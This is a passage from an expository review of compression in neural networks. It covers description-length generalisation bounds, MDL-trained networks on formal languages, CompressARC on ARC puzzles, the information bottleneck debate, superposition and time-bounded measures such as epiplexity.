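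The resulting theorem guarantees much less than it seems to. Their code for the weights depends on which images are in the training set, so a description must also specify the split. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, that takes about 39,000 bits. Suppose a model classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. The chance that a random split would put all 10,000 errors in the test set is about 1 in 2^39,000. Adding 39,000 bits to the description length weakens the bound so much that it can't rule out an event this unlikely. Whatever the regret, the bound therefore allows 10,000 errors on 10,000 test images.

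The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on parts of CIFAR-10, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size and random seed. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test images. This held whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. A direct estimate of how much information the weights held about the training set correlated with these two measures at only 0.25 and 0.08. The correlations with regret were also above 0.9 across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories. Regret was negative for three networks that had barely learned their training data, so in those cases it can't be the length of a description.

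However, the regret is already close to a generalisation gap. Per label, it is the average loss on images that the network had not yet trained on, minus the final training loss. The last block, about an eighth of the images, is encoded using a network trained on the rest. The correlation therefore mostly shows that networks that predicted new images badly during training still did so afterwards. Settings such as weight decay can change both quantities, so the experiments don't show that a shorter description caused better generalisation.

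### How much of weight space works

Another way to measure a network's complexity is by how precisely its weights must be set. The usual count of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter applies when every change in the parameters changes the predictions, but in networks many changes don't. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, replaces the number of parameters with the volume of weight space that works nearly as well as the best weights.

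Suppose a model with two weights needs w₁² + w₂² extra bits per example. The weights that need at most ε extra bits form a disc, whose area is proportional to ε. If only w₁ matters and the extra cost is w₁² bits, they form a strip, whose area is proportional to √ε. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10. Specifying weights in the region therefore takes 6.6 more bits for the disc and 3.3 more for the strip.

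In general, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For the disc λ is 1, and for the strip it is ½. For a simple model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the usual ½ log₂ n bits per parameter.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a two-part code that gives shorter codewords to predictors that fill more of weight space. If the network can represent the true source exactly, the code is longer than the ideal one by λ log₂ n bits, apart from smaller terms. This makes precise one version of the idea that simple functions fill more of weight space.

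They then tested models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many stages of training. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with a larger estimated λ reached that loss with less rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

This result connects two measures of complexity, neither of which measures generalisation. The points also come from successive stages of training, so anything that changes steadily during training could produce part of the pattern. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and Urdshals and colleagues treat the rounding test partly as a check on their estimates.

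The learning coefficient λ is also the same for the early adder and the late one. The invertible matrix that turns one into the other multiplies the volume of the surrounding region of good weights by a constant, which doesn't affect the rate at which that volume shrinks. The weight noise in the previous section did distinguish the two adders, because it had a fixed size.

### Networks that should count

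Researchers have to build a preference for short descriptions into training to find out what it does. Several have done so with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In the language aⁿbⁿ, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that predicts the next symbol can't determine when the b's will start, but if it has counted the a's, it can predict everything after the first b.

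Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, set the weights of a small recurrent network by hand to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's. Its memory holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and it is correct for every n. They then trained networks of the same shape in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings with n up to 21 and worked up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing. One of the numbers in its memory rose and fell like a counter, but imprecisely.

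The usual loss did little to steer training towards the exact solution. The hand-built exact counter and the best trained network had the same training loss to three digits, 0.358, and a network trained for longer reached 0.357 by fitting chance patterns in the sample. A penalty on squared weights also strongly favoured the trained network over the exact counter, which needs weights of 127 to switch parts of the network fully on or off.

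Lan and colleagues used a code that writes each weight as a fraction. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while a number with many digits takes far more. The weights and data together took about 3,920 bits for the exact network and 5,880 for the trained one. They also took random steps away from the exact network and found nothing better nearby. That test is weak because a random step turns round weights into long fractions, so almost any network with round weights would pass it.

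In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) trained networks on this kind of objective. A tiny change in a weight can make the fraction that encodes it much longer, so the code length has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. They instead used an evolutionary search, which could change both the weights and the wiring. The table shows the percentage by which the average code length on test strings exceeded the best possible.

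| Language | Description length | Penalty on absolute weights | Penalty on squared weights | Size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Tiny fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

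A figure can be slightly negative because the test leaves out the longest strings. The searches used the same data and method and differed in the penalty, so the results are evidence about the penalty's effect. Abudy and colleagues add that some of the networks chosen by description length effectively contain counters and stacks. A stack is a memory that keeps track of which bracket to close next. In these networks, a preference for short descriptions did go together with an organised internal mechanism.

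But Abudy and colleagues put an exact network into each starting population, so the searches mainly tested whether each objective would keep that network and didn't have to discover it. For some of the languages, the network came from earlier searches with the same kind of objective. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had trained networks small enough that they could prove several correct on inputs of any length. These proofs go beyond the bound at the start of this section, which covers only strings from the training distribution.

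The shortest total description isn't always exact, either. For strings of two kinds of brackets, the exact network took 579 bits and the 500 training strings another 2,122. The search replaced it with a 327-bit network that encoded the strings in 2,130 bits, which saved 243 bits in total but predicted new strings slightly worse. At that rate, the exact network would give the shorter total description only after about 14,000 strings. Its own description may also be longer partly because of how people wired it. When the search could change only the weights, it found an exact 490-bit version.

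Gradient descent moved away from exact solutions even when it started at them. On the task with one kind of bracket, the excess code length rose from 0.8% to 1.0% with the ordinary loss, and to 5.0% with a penalty on absolute weights. Abudy and colleagues conclude that the objective causes this, though they could not run gradient descent on their own objective.

### A short solution that training misses

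Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a description length for transformers that would be good for any data and also differentiable. Their theoretical standard, which resembles Solomonoff's bound, is that as the transformer grows, the shortest total description should come within a fixed number of bits of the best any computable two-part code can achieve. They proved that such codes exist by building a transformer that reads a program from a prompt and runs it, so describing the weights takes about as many bits as the program plus a constant.

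Their practical version adds noise to the weights, as Hinton and van Camp did, but compares the weights with a mixture of bell curves. Weights that cluster around a few values then have short descriptions. They tested it on parity, using strings longer than those in training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
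| Random | Ordinary loss | not counted | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective therefore favoured the exact solution by a factor of more than 3,000, but gradient descent didn't find it. In a simpler task, Shaw and colleagues saw the bell curves merge into one during training, so the weights had no separate values to cluster around. This may explain part of the failure.

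The experiment shows only that one short solution generalises, and people supplied that solution. An even shorter one might predict worse, as in the brackets example. The theorem's fixed number of bits can also be larger than the most that compression could save on a small dataset.

### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) applied the idea to ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to produce the missing half of another pair. For each puzzle, the paper's method, CompressARC, trains a new network with 76,000 weights on that puzzle alone.

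The network receives random numbers and returns probabilities for the colour of every cell in every grid. Training adjusts both the weights and the distribution of the random numbers. The loss is the number of bits needed to specify the random numbers, given an agreed bell curve, plus the number needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it in freely. If the short description has captured the rule, the network's prediction for the missing grid should follow it too.

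With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. An ordinary image network trained separately on each puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's report, lists CompressARC in third place for that year's paper award.

One puzzle shows unusually clearly what the network stored. The solver has to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. By the end of training, only four of the 18 groups of random numbers still carried information. In those four, Liao and Gu found the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table linking each direction to a colour. A person would use much the same facts to state the rule.

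But Liao and Gu had designed the network with a place for that table, a group of numbers with an entry for every combination of direction and colour. The architecture also treats all colours alike and handles rotated and reflected grids in the same way. Liao and Gu attribute particular abilities, such as connecting dots with lines, to layers they built for the purpose. The ordinary image network differed in both architecture and objective, so the comparison can't show how much the objective contributed.

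CompressARC also doesn't minimise the full description length, because its loss leaves out the weights. Ten grids of 20 × 20 cells, with ten possible colours, take about 13,000 bits to write out. Its 76,000 weights could hold about 270,000 bits if they stored 3.6 bits each, the rate Morris and colleagues measured in language models. In another puzzle, one group of numbers lost most of its information midway through training, but the answer stayed the same. Liao and Gu think the weights had memorised that information. They call leaving out the weights "somewhat reckless" and suggest that counting them might improve the results.

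### Compression and benchmark scores

For large language models, most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found an almost linear relationship between the number of bits per character that models needed to encode new text and their average scores on tests of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. Measuring compression requires no questions or answer keys, which makes it a convenient way to evaluate a model.

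A follow-up on programming, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), found a logarithmic curve instead. It measured compression on unseen code from GitHub, and gave the models some light extra training to make the comparison fairer. On a logarithmic curve, going from 0.8 to 0.4 bits per character raises the score as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2. A short stretch of such a curve looks straight, so results from models that compress about equally well could not distinguish it from a straight line.

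Neither shape shows that compression causes the scores. Larger models trained on more data tend to compress better and score higher, and a common cause like this would produce the same graph. The code lengths also leave out the bits needed to describe the models, so these comparisons measure prediction rather than total description length.

In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) tried to allow for one such factor by relating the bits a model saves to the computation it uses. But they count the bits saved per token, which gives higher scores to models whose tokens cover more text. On their mixed collection, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 compressed text to 8.6% of its original size, and GLM-4 with 9 billion weights compressed it to 8.7%. The two models used similar amounts of computation, yet GLM-4 scored 29% higher. Across models, the score correlated with the amount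 of text per token at more than 0.98.

The comparison across different texts is more informative. Of eleven model families, Llama 3 ranked third at compressing English PDF files, second on computer code and last on Chinese web pages. Compression therefore measures a model's fit to a particular kind of text, and its correlation with test scores depends on choosing text that resembles the test.

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, extended the measure to models that use tools. They compared the number of bits needed to reconstruct a target with and without a tool, such as a program that supplies the legal moves in chess. In five small experiments, the added components shortened the code. Removing one component at a time gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished models. However, the code length excludes the tool itself, so a search tool that returned the exact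 target would reduce the code almost to nothing without making the model better at predicting.

Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons through problems. It comes closest to testing whether better performance requires better compression of ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues found that it made models worse at compressing ordinary text, and that the more elaborate methods used on recent models worsened compression more, even though post-training improves performance on other tasks. Learning to compress text may still have built the abilities in the first place, because post-training starts from a model that already predicts text well.

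## What networks discard about their inputs

So far, compression has meant describing data exactly in few bits, with or without counting the bits for the model. Researchers also use the word when a network's hidden activity keeps only part of the information in an input, which may happen as the input passes through the layers. A network that classifies handwritten digits has to keep the fact that an image shows a 7, but it can drop the slant and thickness of the strokes. This compression is lossy, because nobody could redraw the original image from what is left. It concerns the hidden activity directly, so it might reveal more about representations than code lengths for the data do.

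### Rate and distortion

A phone photo that would take about 25 megabytes as raw pixels takes about 3 as a JPEG, because the format drops colour variations that people hardly notice. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, points out that what such formats discard depends on who will receive the result. An MP3 of a dog whistle, which people can't hear, would probably lose the whole signal.

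Rate-distortion theory, which also goes back to Shannon, asks how few bits (the rate) are enough if we accept a certain amount of error (the distortion). Suppose we want to store a long series of fair coin tosses and can tolerate some wrong entries. If we store half the tosses and guess the rest, we use half a bit per toss and get 25% of them wrong. We do better by fixing a list of long sequences in advance and storing the number of the one closest to the actual tosses. If a fraction D of the entries may be wrong, the lowest possible rate is 1 − h(D) bits per toss, where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. At half a bit per toss, only 11% of the entries need to be wrong.

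### The information bottleneck

For a photo, someone has to decide which errors matter. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and two colleagues proposed around 1999, uses a target Y instead, such as the digit in an image, and counts information as relevant if it helps to predict Y. It measures this with mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another:

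I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here X is the input, T is its representation, and H(X|T) is the entropy of X that remains once T is known. The best representation minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the target is worth compared with a bit about the input.

Suppose people write ten equally common digits, each in one of a hundred equally common styles. An image then carries 9.97 bits, of which 3.32 identify the digit and 6.64 the style.

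| What the representation keeps | Bits about the image | Bits about the digit | Objective with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and style | 9.97 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Digit only | 3.32 | 3.32 | −3.32 |
| Whether the digit is even | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Style only | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the digit is best for any β above 1, and keeping nothing is best for any β below 1. When the input doesn't fully determine the target, different values of β can give solutions in between. These solutions trace out a curve called the information bottleneck bound, which shows the most information about the target that a representation can hold for a given number of bits about the input.

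The objective doesn't depend on whether the rule linking X to Y is simple. If every image had a random label, a representation that held only that label would score just as well. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, acknowledge that mutual information alone can't distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one, and suggest adding a little noise to the rule to reveal the difference.

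### The dispute over two phases

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wanted to know whether ordinary training finds such representations. They trained small networks to sort the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits into two classes. The hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped activation that levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin its activity fell into.

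The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the following thousands of passes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss the compression phase and thought it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. They attributed the compression to noise from using a small random batch of examples at each training step. However, in networks trained on only 5% of the input strings, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label.

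Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explained the difference using a single hidden unit, tanh(wx), whose input x follows a bell curve. With w = 0.1, the unit's activity stays near zero and occupies only a few of the 30 bins used to measure information, so it carries about 2.6 bits. With w = 1, it spreads over all 30 bins and carries 4.9 bits. As w grows further, nearly every input pushes the activity close to −1 or 1, and the information falls towards 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. A ReLU unit's activity has no upper limit, so its information keeps rising.

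The fall in mutual information depends on the bins, because tanh never gives two different inputs exactly the same output. In a network without noise, the activity usually determines a continuous input exactly, so the mutual information is infinite. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training, which is enough to identify every string. When they spaced the bins more tightly near −1 and 1, most of the tanh layers no longer showed compression.

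Using bins or added noise also makes the measured information depend on scale. For a linear unit whose input and added noise both have variance 1, the measured information is 0.5 bits when the input weight is 1. Multiplying the input weight by 10 and dividing the readout weight by 10 raises it to 3.3 bits, although the network still computes the same function. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cites later work by Goldfeld and colleagues, who found that binned estimates can in effect track how tightly the activity clusters.

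Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the other claims. Training on all the examples at once, which removes the noise from random batches, produced much the same compression in tanh networks. ReLU networks generalised without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data overfitted while they compressed. They did find selective forgetting in a linear network given 30 inputs that mattered and 70 that didn't. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones grew. Its information about the whole input never showed a compression phase, so measuring only that would not have revealed the forgetting.

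### Networks whose information is finite

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, kept the information in each layer finite by using hidden units that output only 0 or 1. That information then equals the entropy of the layer's output patterns. Even with 10,000 images, they consider the entropy estimate reliable only for layers of up to about ten units, because in wider layers almost every image may produce a different pattern.

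Across 375 trained networks, the information ended at least 25% below its peak in a large majority of experiments. In one network that read handwritten digits with 96.8% accuracy, a ten-unit layer ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits. This suggests that the layer mapped nearly all the images to ten patterns, one per digit, as in the table above.

However, representations that kept less information didn't consistently give better accuracy on new images. The rank correlation between information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the architecture and the data. A negative correlation means that compressed representations did better. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to keep what the task needs. The networks are tiny by current standards, but the results are the best evidence here on whether compression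 helps, because the measured quantity exists without artificial bins.

### When the encoder has seen the data

In theory, too, a network can compress its hidden activity without generalising. An encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into its representation, could memorise the label of every training image and output only that label, with an arbitrary one for any new image. With ten categories, its representation would contain at most 3.32 bits, but the network's predictions for new images would be useless.

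An earlier conjecture missed this problem by treating the encoder as if someone had fixed it before seeing the data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a corrected bound. For n training examples, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap between the loss on new and training examples is at most about

√((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training set)) / n)

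I(X;T|Y) is the information the representation retains about the input beyond its label. In the digit example, it is 6.64 bits if the representation keeps the style and zero if it keeps only the digit. I(encoder; training set) measures how much the encoder depends on the examples it was trained on. If an encoder has memorised random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories, this term is at least 166,000 bits, or more than three bits per image, so the bound gives no guarantee.

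Yang and colleagues show that the added term is at most the average number of bits needed to write down the weights, so the argument again depends on the model's description length. Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that limiting the information in the hidden layers is one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one.

### Language models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in large language models. Thirty bins for every unit would take too much memory, so they used a coarser method. For each token, they took the list of numbers in a layer, rescaled it to length 1, and compared its direction with 100 random reference directions. They converted the similarities into 100 shares that add up to 1, then averaged these over all the tokens in 10,000 samples of web text. The entropy of the average measures how widely the layer's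 activity spreads over the possible directions.

To estimate information about the input, they subtracted the average entropy for tokens of the same kind, such as every occurrence of "the". If all occurrences of a word point in similar directions, the layer carries a lot of information about that word. They did the same for the text that follows, and also grouped tokens by the last two, three or four tokens of context. Their measure of how well a model compresses, which they call optimality, is

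I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

where X is the preceding text, Y is the following text and Z is the hidden activity averaged over layers.

The training records came mainly from OLMo2, a family of open models. In the 7-billion-weight version, information about the output rose first. Then, as the loss levelled off, information about the input fell and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-weight version followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-weight version drifted slowly away from 1 after the first phase. Size wasn't the only factor, since among the Pythia models, which had much less training data, the 1.4-billion-weight model compressed while the 6.9-billion-weight model was still gaining information late in training.

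Across 47 finished models from six families, optimality had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average score on six benchmarks. Scores also tended to be higher in models with less information about individual input tokens (−0.38), but were barely related to information about the output alone (0.08). Optimality didn't predict how well models followed precise instructions (0.07). The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how well the hidden activity distinguished answers that people preferred from those they rejected. Because these results compare finished models, they have the same weakness as the comparisons between compression and benchmark scores. Conklin and colleagues suggest choosing checkpoints by optimality, but leave testing this to future work.

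A ratio near 1 is an interesting regularity, but it doesn't prove that a model's compression is optimal. The comparison uses the line where the two amounts of information are equal, because the true bottleneck bound couldn't be calculated for models with large vocabularies. That line is a limit only if the hidden activity depends on nothing except X. When X is a single token, the activity also depends on earlier tokens, so it could in principle contain more information about the next token than about the current one.

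The word "forgetting" is also misleading if taken strictly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in a standard transformer with smooth activations and random starting weights, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden activity at the last token, before and after training. They made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activity. They also recovered exact prompts from a layer's hidden activity at every position, by trying possible tokens at each position until the activity matched.

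Both results can be true because the method with 100 reference directions detects only coarse differences. A model can keep two prompts distinct while moving them so close together that later layers process them alike. The activity may still contain most of the information that other methods could read. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that even late layers hold very rich information, and notes that the bottleneck is not guaranteed to be optimal.

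Conklin and colleagues describe training as lossy compression of the training data, but their measurements concern the text a model is currently reading. How much the weights store about the training text is a separate question, since a model could store very little of its training data and still preserve every detail of a prompt.

### More features than dimensions

A layer can also save space through superposition, in which it represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input, such as whether a text mentions a dog. If each feature has its own direction in the space of hidden activity, a layer of n units has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. For the layer to represent more than n features, some of their directions must overlap.

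For example, a network with two units can assign five features to directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Its activity is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activity by that feature's direction entry by entry, adds up the products, subtracts 0.31 and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Features present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
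|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readout recovers it at reduced strength, with no false positives. However, features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same activity as feature 2 at 62% strength, so no readout could distinguish these inputs. The arrangement works well if features are rare enough that such combinations hardly ever occur.

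In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this form and found that they put more features into a layer as the features became rarer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a way to measure this when nobody knows the true features. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a large set of candidate features with only a few active at a time. From each candidate's share p of the total activity, they calculate an effective number of features,

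F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

and divide it by the number of units. Five equally active features in two units give 5/2 = 2.5.

On small networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. The measure fell sharply when a network switched from memorising its training examples to generalising. The results also contradicted a popular explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, which is that overlapping features interfere with each other. If so, training networks to resist such changes should reduce superposition, but on simple tasks with plenty of units it increased the effective number of features. Bereska and colleagues describe superposition as compression beyond the lossless limit, but that limit assumes one feature per unit, and a unit with enough precision could hold several features in its digits.

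Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 hidden ReLU units to apply the ReLU rule separately to each of 100 rarely active inputs. When they penalised the fourth power of the errors instead of the square, which gives large errors much more weight, the network appeared to handle all 100. Given the pattern of connections, a description with only three numbers reproduced most of the network's performance.

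These savings have limits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that if a single linear map must recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. For some families of tasks, computing the results also takes a wider layer than storing them.

Toy networks show that superposition occurs in at least some situations, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracts features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Evidence from large models is less direct. Researchers usually look for features in them with sparse autoencoders, which have room for more features than the layer has units, so a long list of features is weak evidence of superposition unless the features also prove to be real parts of how the model works.

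### Which distinctions survive, and how they are arranged

Conklin argues that lossy compression also shapes the geometry of a representation, because discarding detail puts things with similar roles close together. This is true of inputs the network no longer distinguishes. If a layer keeps only the digit, all 7s produce the same pattern whatever their style. But the patterns for the ten digits can lie anywhere, as long as they stay distinct. We could swap the patterns for 3 and 8 and adjust the next layer to match, and the representation would still carry 3.32 bits about the image and 3.32 about the digit. Reversible changes to the hidden activity don't affect mutual information, so it doesn't determine the layout, which Braun and colleagues also found was free to vary.

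Noise or a limited readout can narrow that freedom. Noisy activity makes patterns that lie close together easy to confuse, so it matters which ones are neighbours. In the example with five features, two that often occur together should be next to each other on the circle, because the readout recovers both there but misses both if they are two places apart.

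## What a learner with limited computing power can extract

The code lengths so far did not depend on how much computing time the receiver has. Computing time matters for data that are easy to produce but hard to predict. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string of zeros and ones. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits. The program and the seed describe the string completely, so its Kolmogorov complexity is far less than a million bits. But someone who doesn't know the seed would have to search among 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds.

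Cryptographers call a pseudorandom generator secure if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially, can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. No efficient learner can compress the output of a secure generator, because coin tosses almost never compress and the learner could use that difference to tell the two apart. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

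AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its trained network has tens of millions of weights, and it plays better than any human. But the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program can carry out the training, so the trained network contains very little information by Kolmogorov's measure.

### Three apparent paradoxes

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses three standard conclusions from information theory that fit badly with experience. It traces these conflicts to the assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power.

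By one argument, deterministic computation can't create information, because a description of the input and the program is also a description of the output. This seems to make it pointless to train AlphaZero, or to train models on synthetic data, which other models generate.

Another is that order makes no difference. Learning x and then y gives the same total information as learning y and then x:

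H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

The order of the data can matter a great deal to a learner with limited computing power. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is much harder. Language models also predict English better from left to right than in reverse.

The remaining paradox is that a model may have to learn more than the process that produced its data, even though no model can predict the data better than that process. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

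### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Their solution is to put a time limit on the two-part code. For a limit of T steps, they consider every program P that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and draw samples, within T steps. They then choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the random data, and E is the average over the datasets that the source could produce. The two parts of this minimum are

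S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[−log₂ P*(X)]

S_T, the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures the structure in the data that a learner can extract within the time limit. H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random.

A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives each outcome a probability of ½. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for any polynomial time limit, a pseudorandom string with an unknown seed has nearly the same time-bounded entropy and epiplexity as coin tosses, although its Shannon entropy is only 256 bits, the length of the seed.

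They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that epiplexity can grow without limit. But the proof guarantees growth only in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, which is on the order of 20 bits for a million bits of data. Measurements provide the evidence that real data contain far more structure than this.

The definition limits the program's running time, but not the time needed to find the program. A short, fast program can compute a secret parity, so under the definition the parity's labels have small epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy, even when gradient descent can't learn them. Finzi and colleagues mention that one could count only the models a particular training procedure can reach, and their measurements in effect do this.

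### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks, usually transformers, and count the training as part of the running time. A network with N weights needs about 6N operations for each training token and 2N for each token it then encodes. For each computing budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description.

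The simpler estimate of the model's length comes from the prequential code and equals the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. On pure noise the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases. Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, so the result need not be an upper limit itself, and a program of that length might not run within the time limit.

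*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method that produces an actual code for a trained network, the student. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student and the same random seed. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of possible training batches. The sender chooses one by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the probabilities of a second network, the teacher, which usually trains on real data. The sender transmits only the batch's number, the receiver regenerates the batch, and both train their copies of the student on it.

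On average, the number takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. For the four-letter source from the first section, the divergence between a teacher with the true probabilities and a student that assigns the letters equal probabilities is 0.25 bits per letter, so choosing a batch of a million letters takes about 250,000 bits. Sending one particular batch using the student's probabilities would take 2 million bits. The method takes fewer bits because any typical batch from the teacher will do. Once the student matches the teacher, further batches take almost no bits, however unpredictable the letters remain.

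Actually sending a network this way could require searching an astronomical number of batches. Researchers who only want the code length can instead draw batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. Finzi and colleagues found this 2 to 10 times slower than using the loss curve. The loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly. Qiu and colleagues found that among networks with the same loss, larger ones had much shorter codes, so code length does not simply reflect the number of weights.

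### Three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues first applied these measures to cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once by a fixed rule. A cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. A transformer received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | New state of each cell | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
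|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Falls quickly and levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Does not fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

For a learner with limited computing power, deterministic computation can create randomness, structure or neither. Rule 15 only shifts the pattern, because its 48 reversals cancel out. Rule 30 produces a row that the networks could not distinguish from noise, although the starting row determines it completely. Rule 54 produces patterns that are partly predictable with enough effort. The three programs are almost equally long and run for the same number of steps, so neither program length nor running time explains the difference.

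### The order of the data

When rule 30 ran for only eight steps, a transformer learned to predict the final row from the starting row as well as possible. When it had to predict the starting row from the final one, its loss stayed above the theoretical minimum. Finzi and colleagues proved that such a gap must exist for any one-way permutation, a reversible function that is easy to compute but hard to invert.

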